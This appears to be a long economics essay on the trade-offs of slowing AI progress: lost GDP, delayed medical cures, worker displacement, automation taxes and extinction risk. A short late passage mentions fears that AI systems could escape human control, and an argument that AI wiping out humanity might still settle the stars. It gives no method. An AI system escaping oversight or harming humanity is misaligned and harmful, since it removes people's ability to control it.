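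Some people accept that delay costs lives and still want to slow AI. *The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes faster AI as perhaps the best chance for the writer's grandparents, who are in their nineties, to live more than a few years longer. The writer still wants to slow down because of the risk of a catastrophe. Amodei, who survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, also has high hopes for cures but calls for slower progress. They disagree with Andreessen and Barnett mainly about whether the losses from a delay exceed the harm it prevents.

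### Income lost in 2030

The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues can be used to estimate the lost income. Suppose everything AI does to the US economy happens exactly one year late. At the start of 2030, GDP would then be only as far above its path without AI as it would otherwise have been at the start of 2029. In the substantial scenario, the steps are:

- Without a delay, GDP is 8.3 percent above the path, or 0.080 in logarithms.
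- Over the previous year the economy grew by 5.4 percent instead of 2 percent, so AI added 0.034.
- A year earlier the gap was therefore 0.080 − 0.034 = 0.046, or 4.7 percent.
- The delay costs 8.3 − 4.7 = 3.6 percent of the GDP expected without AI.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI, no delay | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| The same after a year's delay | 1.2% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
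| GDP lost | 0.4% | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| Annual loss per American | $400 | $3,600 | $16,600 |
| GDP lost if only AI's abilities are a year late | 0.2% | 1.8% | 9.4% |

The dollar figures assume a GDP of $100,000 per person without AI, roughly what the United States is on course to reach in 2030 at today's prices.

Lost GDP overstates what people would lose, because about 30 percent of the extra output only replaces worn-out equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56.3 percent larger than without AI. Capital is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, and 5 percent of it wears out each year, so replacing the worn-out part of the extra capital takes 0.563 × 3.5 × 0.05 = 9.9 of the 32.4 points of extra GDP.

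The delay also postpones unemployment. In the extreme scenario, the rate would reach 11.9 percent at the start of 2031 instead of 2030, and office workers would keep their jobs and pay for longer. Builders and cooks would wait longer for large raises. Since AI barely changes workers' total pay in that scenario, nearly all of the $16,600 would have gone to owners of capital. A household that owns little capital would lose hardly any income from the delay, unless the government had planned to share out the gains.

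The last row of the table separates slower development from slower adoption. In the substantial scenario, the task gain (reach × diffusion × gain per task) is 0.249 × 0.285 × 0.422 = 0.030 in 2029 and 0.054 in 2030. If AI's abilities are a year late but adoption stays on schedule, the 2030 gain is 0.249 × 0.40 × 0.422 = 0.042, so the economy loses half as much as it would if both were a year late. This is an approximation, and firms might adopt AI more slowly if it improved more slowly.

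One commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects far more from adoption alone. The commenter thinks growth would comfortably exceed 5 percent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, because people would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. Another commenter was very sceptical. The substantial scenario produces about that much growth with AI abilities that keep improving, so adoption would have to add a lot of growth to make up for the lack of further improvement.

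The effect of the delay after 2030 depends on whether AI raises the level of GDP or its long-run growth rate. If the gain levelled off at 8.3 percent, the delayed economy would catch up, and the losses over all years would add up to about 8.3 percent of one year's GDP. If AI permanently raised growth from 2 to 5.4 percent, the delayed economy would always be about 3.3 percent poorer than it would have been without the delay.

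Lost income is also easier to make up for than a lost life. A government could borrow to pay people in 2030 and repay the debt out of the higher incomes of 2035. That doesn't help much in very poor countries, where low income itself kills people and governments can borrow less, but the three scenarios cover only the United States.

### How long cures would be delayed

A second article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people are, but slowing general AI models might slow medicine anyway. Barnett expects general-purpose agents to do much more for health than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, because new treatments depend on whole industries. He points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, since nobody could yet produce liquid helium on a large scale.

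The MRI example also counts against the premise that a year's slowdown delays cures by a full year. If factories, hospitals and equipment determine when patients get a treatment, discovering it a year later may not make them wait any longer. They would wait longer if the AI would also have helped to build the factories.

If AI finds a drug a year later, patients get it a year later, even when clinical trials are long. With eight years of testing, a drug found in 2030 reaches patients in 2038, and the same drug found in 2031 reaches them in 2039. The delay is shorter only if the drug would have had to wait for a trial anyway. For example, if hospitals can start trials of 100 new drugs a year and 300 are already waiting, a new drug would start its trials three years from now whether AI found it today or in a year. In practice, companies would move a much better drug to the front of the queue,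 so the most valuable discoveries would probably still be delayed by most of the year.

Faster progress after a pause might make up for some of the lost time. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms could keep improving while AI development is paused, so progress could be very fast once it resumes, though he considers such a jump dangerous. He also warns that a short pause could turn into a lasting ban, which would delay the benefits by far more than a year.

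Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slower progress. If so, the losses from a single year of delay would be only part of the total.

### Deaths caused by later cures

About 62 million people die each year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. If a treatment that would save a million people a year arrives in 2037 instead of 2036, a million people die who could have lived longer. The deaths from a year's slowdown therefore equal the number that AI's treatments would eventually prevent each year, multiplied by how many years the slowdown delays those treatments.

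No one knows how many diseases AI will make curable, so the table uses three illustrative sets of assumptions rather than a forecast. The high case is close to what Amodei hopes for. In the low case, AI mainly adds some useful drugs to those that researchers would have found anyway.

| Worldwide | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths that the treatments would prevent | 5% | 20% | 80% |
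| Delay to treatments from a year's slowdown | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of patients affected by the delay | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Time until the treatments would have arrived | 20 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Deaths from the slowdown | 0.4 million | 4.7 million | 50 million |

The high figure is 128 times the low one, mostly because of the share of deaths that AI could prevent, which alone changes the result by a factor of 16. The length of the delay changes it by a factor of 4, and the share of patients affected by a factor of 2. The arrival date doesn't change the count, though it matters to anyone who gives later deaths less weight.

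A commenter on *The costs of caution* objects that medicine can already cure many of the worst diseases, but people still die of them because they can't pay. A year's delay in AI would make no difference to patients who would never get the new treatments, but it could matter to those who would get them late. If a drug reaches rural clinics ten years after its discovery because its patent has to expire first, discovering it a year later makes those patients wait a year longer. If the drug is late because the clinics have to be built first, a later discovery may not lengthen the wait.

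### Cures compared with deaths after job loss

About 3 million Americans die each year. In the middle case, a year's slowdown would lead to 300,000 extra American deaths if all US patients could get the treatments. If each of these people would have lived ten more years, the loss would be 3 million years of life. A delay could also save some lives, because mass layoffs shorten lives.

In the extreme scenario, unemployment in 2030 is 8.1 percentage points higher than without AI, so about 14 million more people are out of work. If each lost 1 to 1.5 years of life, the Pennsylvania rate, the total would be 14 to 21 million years. That rate is probably too high for most workers. In the substantial scenario, about 1.4 million more people are out of work, and at the same rate they would lose 1.4 to 2 million years.

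Delaying AI progress by a year would not prevent most of the years of life lost to layoffs, because nearly as many people would still lose their jobs a year later. If 4 percent of the affected workers retire during the extra year, the delay saves at most about 0.8 million years of life in the extreme scenario. But it also loses 3 million, because disease keeps killing people until a cure arrives.

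The delay would save more years of life if it also softened the transition, by spreading the layoffs over a longer period or giving the government time to prepare. If this prevented a third to a half of the harm, about the share of displaced workers' earnings losses that comes from a bad labour market, the delay would save 5 to 10 million years of life in the extreme scenario and 0.5 to 1 million in the substantial one. On these assumptions, later cures would lose more years of life than the delay saves unless displacement is very large and the delay softens it. An AI powerful enough to cause the extreme scenario would probably also find more cures than the middle case assumes.

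Pricing these deaths lets us compare them with lost income. US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones in a Stanford GSB article (2026). At that value, 300,000 deaths cost $3 trillion, or about 9 percent of the GDP expected for 2030. However, most people who die are old and have fewer years to gain than the average person. If each person loses ten years of life, with each year valued at $433,000 and discounted at 3 percent a year, the total is $1.1 trillion, or 3.3 percent of GDP, which is close to the income lost in the substantial scenario.

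### Discounting and very long lives

Discounting a benefit means counting it for less the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, a year of life ten years from now counts as 0.74 of a year today, and one 100 years from now counts as 0.05. Economists discount money partly because people will probably be richer later and need each dollar less. That reason doesn't obviously apply to years of life. The usual reason for discounting them is pure time preference, which means people simply care less about what happens later.

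Discounting matters most if AI could stop ageing. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with the average of about 40 years that people alive now have left.

The average person's chance of dying in a given year is about 0.76 percent (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). Multiplying that chance by the life each person would lose gives the expected loss from a year's delay. The table assumes that, without the delay, AI would have saved everyone who dies during the year.

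| Extra life for each person saved | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28 days | 26 days | 24 days |
| 1,400 years | 10.6 years | 6 months | 3 months |

An end to ageing makes the loss from the delay 140 times as large without discounting, but less than four times as large at a 3 percent discount rate. Someone who expects AI to stop ageing and doesn't discount will therefore regard even a short pause as a disaster, while someone who doubts either assumption will see a loss closer to those at stake in other health policies.

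Bostrom's own formulas make short delays look worse than this. They give everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the actual number.

He also shows that a higher discount rate can instead favour speed. If AI makes life much better as well as longer, impatient people want the improvement soon.

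### Whose interests count

These estimates count only people alive today, and even those people have different interests. Bostrom notes that a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. Such a person can wait for safer AI, but people who are old or seriously ill often can't, and people with hard lives have more to gain from change. If a society gives extra weight to the worst off, the case for speed gets stronger, provided they would receive the benefits.

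Others may think that a full life lasts about 70 years and that further years add little. That view would give priority to the young, and so favour waiting. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure or ease. He adds that very old people value their time highly even today, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

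Bostrom says his analysis by itself does not support any policy, because real pauses can fail in many ways and other people's interests matter too. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, and he finds that position abhorrent.

The result changes completely if future people count as much as those alive now. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. Our local group of galaxy clusters has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling these stars would mean more than ten trillion people who never live.

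Despite this seemingly overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that, or 10 million years of delay. Bostrom already argued in 2003 that speed also matters to those who care only about existing people, because those people have to live long enough to enjoy what technology brings.

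Discounting changes this more than any other assumption. At 3 percent a year, a future of constant value is worth about 33 times its first year, however long it lasts. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less important just because it happens later.

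Barnett rejects the argument for other reasons. He thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so the known harm to living people should count for more. He also argues that AI systems that wiped out humanity could build their own civilisation and settle the stars. That would be a disaster for eight billion people, but it would not leave the universe empty, whereas an asteroid impact might. One commenter replies that it still matters what such a civilisation would be like, since its inhabitants could suffer terribly.

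*Astronomical Waste* supports delay only when the delay makes humanity's survival more likely. If a government slowed AI purely to protect jobs and the risk of extinction stayed the same, total utilitarians would have to count the year of delay as a loss.

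## Compensating displaced workers or slowing adoption

Economists often answer calls to slow AI by saying that governments should let output grow and compensate the people who lose. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, describe this as a common view in their profession, though they don't fully share it. The argument is that slowing AI reduces total income, while a transfer mostly moves income from one person to another. This argument holds only if governments pay the compensation.

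### What full compensation would cost

Korinek and colleagues calculate the cost for their extreme scenario. To hold cognitive workers' income in 2030 at its path without AI, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to them. If GDP without AI is 100, the steps are:

- Cognitive workers would have earned 62.4 percent of all pay, or 0.624 × 60 = 37.4.
- With AI they earn 31 percent less, a loss of 11.6.
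- GDP with AI is 132.4, so the transfer is 11.6 ÷ 132.4 = 8.8 percent of GDP.

This is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) combined. The amount would be about $3.9 trillion a year if GDP per American would have been $100,000 without AI. Korinek and colleagues write that no government has responded to technological change with transfers on this scale.

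They also model a less favourable mix of assumptions. AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers in 90 percent of its uses and creates no new tasks. Displaced workers have as much trouble changing occupation as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce. GDP is then only 7.2 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers takes a transfer equal to 84 percent of that gain.

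That figure understates how affordable compensation is. The rise in GDP equals everyone else's gains minus cognitive workers' losses, so the gains that could fund compensation are larger than the rise in GDP.

| GDP without AI = 100 | Extreme scenario | Less favourable mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in GDP | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Cognitive workers' loss, which the transfer makes good | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Everyone else's gain before the transfer | 44.0 | 13.2 |
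| Transfer as a share of the rise in GDP | 36% | 84% |
| Transfer as a share of everyone else's gain | 26% | 46% |

AI therefore passes the compensation test in both cases. But in the less favourable one, the winners would have to give up almost half of what they gained, and more if the taxes discouraged investment. If each dollar of revenue cost them $1.50, they would give up more than two thirds. They would have good reason to lobby against the taxes. Korinek and colleagues warn that growth alone won't get the money to the people who lose out.

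### What compensation programmes have achieved

The closest American precedent for compensating displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. It offers longer unemployment benefits, subsidised retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay cut when someone takes a lower-paying job. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, cite an estimate that for every dollar of pay that workers lost to trade disruptions, TAA payments rose by less than one cent and government transfers of all kinds rose by about ten cents.

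One reason is that officials must first certify that trade caused a layoff, a process Lehr and Restrepo describe as expensive, error-prone and subjective. The programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

People who did get help seem to have benefited. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although by the tenth year they were no longer earning more than the others. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later studied the programme's wage insurance, which was open only to workers aged 50 or over, and found that eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run.

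The evidence on retraining more generally is mixed. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes that help unemployed people find work. On average, the programmes had almost no effect at first but raised employment two or three years later, especially if they taught new skills. Displaced workers therefore need money to live on in the meantime. Some programmes also help one jobseeker get a job that another would otherwise have got.

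A programme for people displaced by AI would have trouble deciding who qualifies. An insurer might adopt AI, lose customers and close an office in the same year, and nobody could say for certain which clerks AI had displaced. Young people the insurer never hired because of AI would have no layoff to report. A government can avoid the problem by supporting everyone with a low income, but then much of the money goes to people whose difficulties have nothing to do with AI.

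### When displaced workers cannot borrow

If displaced workers were compensated in full and on time, governments would have little reason to slow automation for their sake. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study what a government should do when it can't compensate them this way. In their model, displaced workers take time to move to other occupations and can't borrow enough to live on until their pay recovers. Firms then automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about equality.

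Suppose the last program an insurer buys cuts a clerk's pay by $100 this year but raises it by $102 next year, when she has found other work in a slightly richer economy. If she could borrow $100 now at 2 percent interest and repay the loan with next year's $102, she would lose nothing.

But no bank will lend to her, and she has $30,000 to spend this year and $40,000 next year. If her utility is logarithmic, $102 next year is worth 102 × 30,000 ÷ 40,000 = $76.50 to her today, so the program leaves her $23.50 worse off. The insurer has no reason to take this into account, because its owners have savings and can wait a year for their money, so they compare the two years at the market interest rate.

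If the insurer didn't buy that program, the clerk would gain and the insurer's owners would lose almost nothing, because the program barely paid for itself. In a simple version of their model, Beraja and Zorzi prove that a tax on automation, combined with policies that influence how workers change jobs, can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. To set aside concerns about equality, they weight people's welfare so that moving money from rich to poor doesn't by itself count as a gain.

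They then fit a more detailed model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, when about 56 percent of workers had such jobs. Workers who change occupation lose 18 percent of their productivity permanently, because some of their skills are of no use in the new job. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to almost 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

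| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption | For someone who spends $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$400 a year |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% | −$95 a year |
| People who start work later | −0.08% | −$40 a year |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% | +$100 a year |

The overall gain is small, and some people lose, unlike in the simple version. In an earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) found a gain of 3.8 percent, almost 20 times as large, from a policy that delayed the halfway point from 20 years to 46.5. For the published version, they set the model to match how fast pay in routine jobs actually fell behind. Slowing automation produces a gain in both versions, but its size depends heavily on the assumptions.

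The government could instead pay workers, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation $19,116 to help as much as the tax does. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, or 40 times what TAA's 2022 budget would be worth if Congress renewed it every year. In the 2022 draft, a single payment of $10,000 to each of these workers raised welfare by only 0.3 percent when the measure of welfare left out equality. With equality included, the payment raised welfare by 3.0 percent, the tax by 5.9 percent and the two together by 8.7 percent, so a government that cares about equality would want both.

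Loans would deal with the borrowing problem more directly. A government could lend displaced workers enough to live on while they retrain, then collect repayments as a share of their later pay, as some countries do with student loans. This would help workers whose pay recovers, but the others need a transfer because they would have no extra income to repay a loan with.

### A tax that fades as workers move

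Lehr and Restrepo study a government that does care who gets the money. It values a dollar more when it goes to someone with less to spend, and displaced workers have less to spend while they look for a way out of their old jobs. The central question is then how long they take to leave those jobs.

To estimate how quickly workers leave jobs disrupted by technology, Lehr and Restrepo use data on US clerical, sales, production and transport jobs from 1985 to 2007. Pay in these jobs fell far behind pay elsewhere. The people who held them in 1985 suffered about 70 percent of that decline, and by 2007 their pay had grown 16 percent less than that of similar workers. They would have escaped most of the decline if they had moved to other work quickly, so Lehr and Restrepo conclude that only about 2.7 percent of workers left these jobs each year. At that rate, 24 percent have left after ten years,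 and it takes 26 years for half of them to leave.

In their model, these workers' income falls by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovers by 2025. Over their whole lives, automation leaves them 1 to 3 percent worse off, while everyone else ends up about 8 percent better off. Slightly simplified, the tax that best balances these interests is

(pay of workers still in disrupted jobs ÷ firms' spending on the technology) × extra value of a dollar to those workers × fall in their pay when firms use more of the technology

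Suppose these workers earn $200 billion in total and firms spend $100 billion on the technology. Suppose also that a dollar is worth 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and that their pay falls by 0.2 percent when firms use 1 percent more of the technology. The best tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 percent. If half of the workers later leave and firms double their spending, the best tax falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 percent. The tax is now a worse way to help because it raises the pay of fewer people and applies to more technology.

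With the historical data, the best tax is 7.5 to 10 percent in the first decade and then falls, reaching 1 percent by 2020 in the fastest case. If workers can save, the best policy almost completely holds back automation for about five years, which gives them time to save and look for other jobs. The tax makes disrupted workers better off by 2 to 4 percent of consumption, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and makes everyone else worse off by 1 to 2 percent.

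Higher pay in the old jobs may also keep people in them. Lehr and Restrepo find that if workers respond strongly to pay, the tax on automation should fade faster, and the government may eventually want to subsidise automation to encourage workers to leave.

They also let the government raise income taxes to pay for more generous benefits. The best policy adds only about one percentage point to income tax and leaves the automation tax almost unchanged, because most of the extra benefits would go to people whom automation hadn't hurt. If the government could identify the workers automation had hurt and pay only them, it would have no reason to tax automation at all.

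### Why slower progress costs more than a tax

A tax on automation and slower technological progress can protect the same jobs at very different costs. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and software could save $1 on one of them, $2 on another, and so on up to $100, so firms automate them all. The table compares a tax of $5 per automated task with slower progress that leaves the software $5 more expensive per task. In both cases, firms leave a task to people if software would have saved $5 or less on it.

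| | Tax of $5 per task | Software costs $5 more per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people keep | 5 | 5 |
| Savings lost on those tasks | $15 | $15 |
| Extra cost on the other 95 tasks | $475, which the government receives | $475, which nobody receives |
| Loss to the economy | $15 | $490 |

The tax costs the economy little because it only stops firms from automating tasks where they had almost nothing to gain. If the tax doubles to $10, people keep ten tasks and the loss rises to $55, almost four times as much. Economists call such a loss second-order, meaning that it grows roughly with the square of the tax and is tiny when the tax is small. The loss from slower progress is first-order, so it grows roughly in proportion to the setback and is large even when the setback is small. It rises from $490 to $955 when the extra cost doubles.

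Workers benefit equally from a small tax on automation and from slower progress, since they keep the same tasks either way. The tax therefore raises welfare whenever displaced workers need the money more than others do, whereas slower progress may lower it. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had improved at half its actual speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even without any tax on automation. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model, because the government can use the tax to limit adoption as much as it likes.

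This is a strong argument for slowing adoption instead of development, but it assumes that the government imposes the tax. Without a tax, slower progress can raise welfare if displaced workers have to cut their spending sharply, they are slow to find other work, and the technology improves quickly at first. Routine automation didn't meet these conditions well enough for slower progress to help, but rapid AI progress might.

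The argument also depends on how a government slows adoption. Suppose it requires a review that costs firms $5 for every task they automate. The review brings in no revenue, so the economy loses $490, the same as with slower progress. A ban on automating only the five least profitable tasks would cost $15, but regulators would have to know which tasks those were. A tax doesn't require this knowledge, because firms decide which tasks are no longer worth automating.

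### Other reasons to tax or redirect automation

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax system encourages too much automation. They estimate that taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of the return to labour in the 2010s, but only about 10 percent of the return to software and equipment, and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose a clerk at an insurer would check a claim for $15, and a 25 percent tax on her pay raises the insurer's cost to $20. Software that costs $17 plus 5 percent tax would cost the insurer $17.85. The insurer switches to the software, even though it uses $17 of resources to do work the clerk would have done for $15.

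Acemoglu and colleagues find that if Congress left all other taxes as they were, the best automation tax would be 10.15 percent, and it would raise employment by 1.14 percent. But they also find that the best tax rates on labour and capital, about 18 percent and 27 percent respectively, would raise employment by 4.02 percent and make a separate automation tax unnecessary.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles favour taxing robots until the workers displaced by robots have retired. The tax is unnecessary after that because younger people can choose other occupations. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning give a reason for a permanent tax. If a technology lowers the pay of low earners relative to high earners, taxing it helps low earners without rewarding people who choose to work less, which income support can do.

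These two papers leave out part of what makes displacement painful. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) note in slides on *Inefficient Automation* that workers in Costinot and Werning's model can change occupation instantly, and that those in Guerreiro and colleagues' model can borrow freely. Adding slow occupation changes or limits on borrowing would probably strengthen the case for a temporary tax.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) consider changing what inventors work on so that new technology raises demand for workers. For example, a government might fund AI that helps nurses do more of a doctor's work instead of AI that replaces receptionists. They find that steering is more useful where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point it becomes less useful and the best policy shifts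 towards redistribution. Inventors would then do more good by improving people's lives directly than by making workers more productive.

| Work | Why the government should act | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | While workers move |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers need the money more | While workers move |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Current workers can't easily switch | Until they retire |
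| Costinot and Werning | Technology widens pay gaps | As long as it does so |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Taxes favour machines over people | Until Congress fixes those taxes |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Safety nets work badly | Until labour has lost much of its value |

Some economists think that taxing machines would hurt workers. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours technological innovation, argued that higher taxes on machinery would considerably slow wage growth. In the model of *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, the best policy for workers is to cut taxes on capital, along with transfers, while automation spreads. But workers end up only 0.7 percent better off, compared with 21.6 percent for business owners, which makes this a weak case for cutting taxes for workers' sake.

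### Whether these results apply to AI

AI could displace workers much faster than earlier automation did. At the exit rate that Lehr and Restrepo estimate, only about a tenth of workers would leave disrupted jobs in four years. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth in less than four years. People might leave faster if their jobs disappeared completely, but many would have no other job to go to. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation brings larger gains when pay in automated jobs falls behind faster. When they assumed that machines wear out twice as quickly, as AI software may, the gain stayed almost the same, at 0.19 percent.

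However, a tax of 5 to 10 percent would do little to slow AI where it is far cheaper than people. If software checks a claim for $3 and a clerk for $20, a 10 percent tax raises the cost of the software to $3.30, and the insurer still switches. For the average task that AI takes over in the substantial scenario, the tax would have to be more than 57 percent to keep firms from switching. A tax high enough to keep the clerk would no longer be cheap for the economy, because every claim the clerk checked would waste $17. A moderate tax on highly productive AI is therefore mainly a way to raise money, which the government could use to compensate displaced workers.

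Moderate taxes would have more effect on so-so AI, which saves firms little and does workers the most harm for each dollar it adds to output.

General income support also becomes better targeted as AI displaces more workers. It was a poor remedy for routine automation partly because most of it went to people whom automation hadn't hurt. If AI lowers the pay of most cognitive workers, who are the majority of the workforce, much more of the support will reach people who have lost from AI. The total cost rises, but so does the capital income that the government can tax. The better targeting supports Korinek and Stiglitz's view that redistribution should eventually take over.

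A temporary tax on automation may also end before the harm does. In Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), a university news article, Zorzi says that governments don't need to tax automation in the long run if new workers can train for occupations that are less at risk. But the US data show AI affecting young people first, and it isn't clear which occupations will stay safe. If AI removes the junior jobs in which lawyers or programmers learn their work, it will also harm people who are still at school. A tax that ends when today's workers have moved or retired would do little for them.

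Governments would also struggle to decide what to tax. They can count industrial robots, but a law firm may use the same AI subscription to replace a paralegal and to help a lawyer. A tax on the subscription would discourage both uses. Lehr and Restrepo's results apply only to technology that replaces people, not to technology that makes them more productive. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would also make drug research more expensive.

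Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could instead cut subsidies for automation, as South Korea has done, or make firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes when they lay people off because of automation. Cutting subsidies is probably easiest, since governments already decide who gets them. Severance rules would protect people who already have jobs. But firms have so far responded to AI mostly by hiring fewer young people, and the rules might make them hire even fewer.

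International competition also makes it harder for one country to protect jobs by slowing adoption. If the United States taxes AI in call centres, a bank can move its calls to a country that doesn't, and American workers lose their jobs anyway. The government could tax imported services as well, although these are harder to track than goods. Hospitals, builders and restaurants have to be near their customers, so a tax on their use of AI would be much harder to avoid. Slowing AI development in one country would protect workers there even less, because employers could buy AI models from abroad.

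Temporary protection can also become permanent. When Colombia opened its economy to imports in 1990, it cut most of its tariffs within two years, partly because the government feared that opponents would stop a slower reform halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level even after ten years, but they assume that the government keeps its promise to finish the reform. Firms that profit from a tax on their competitors' AI would have good reason to ask for extensions, so a law that sets the end date in advance would be safer than one that leaves it to later governments.

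Even a well-designed tax could do more harm than good if it delayed medical progress. A gain of 0.20 percent of consumption every year for 50 years, discounted at 3 percent a year, is worth about 5 percent of one year's consumption, or 3.5 percent of GDP. In the middle case for medical progress, the American lives lost to a year's slowdown are valued at almost the same amount, 3.3 percent of GDP. With faster displacement, the gain from slowing adoption could be several times as large, but a government would still do better to exempt hospitals and laboratories from the tax.

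## When AI may also cause a catastrophe

Many people who want to slow AI worry more about a catastrophe than about jobs. They fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone start a deadly epidemic. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or never recovers from such an event. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of this risk was about 10 percent.

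For anyone who takes estimates of extinction risk from AI seriously, job losses add little to the case for slowing AI. Americans have about 40 years left to live on average, so extinction would take roughly 13.6 billion years of life from them. A delay that lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 13.6 million years in expectation. Easing the transition for workers would save 5 to 10 million years, even in the extreme scenario.

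The cost of delay also looks smaller. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the substantial scenario, a year's delay costs the average American about $3,600 in income and, in the middle case for cures, about $3,300 in health. The delay makes up for both losses if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. With the extreme scenario's income losses and the high case for cures, and assuming each person saved by the cures lives ten years longer, it would have to lower the risk by 0.43 points.

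These sums assume that people use the delay to make AI safer.

### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. Suppose consumption grows at a rate g while people use advanced AI, and each year of use carries a risk δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption c is e^(gT) times today's level, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and risk happen at once, and survivors keep their new income for good. Society then chooses T to maximise

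e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and being dead has a utility of zero. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, and loses δ × u(c). It is therefore worth continuing as long as

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. The right side, g/δ, is the growth gained per unit of risk. Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, which makes the right side 10, though he admits that he made up the risk figure.

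As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The left side rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility formula. With today's consumption set to 1:

- **Logarithmic utility**, u = 6 + ln(c). The left side is also 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4. Consumption is then 55 times today's. Getting there takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction.
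- **Bounded utility**, u = 7 − 1/c. The left side is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 57 percent above today's level. This takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of 4 percent.

Under the bounded formula, society should accept much less risk because people already have a utility of 6 and no income can raise it above 7. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the right side would be 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either formula. Small differences in a risk that nobody can measure well can therefore change the recommended period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

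Jones finds the logarithmic result hard to accept in the extreme case, where it implies that society should take any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited income. Many economists use formulas in which extra income loses value faster than it does in the logarithmic one.

### Why cures justify more risk than income does

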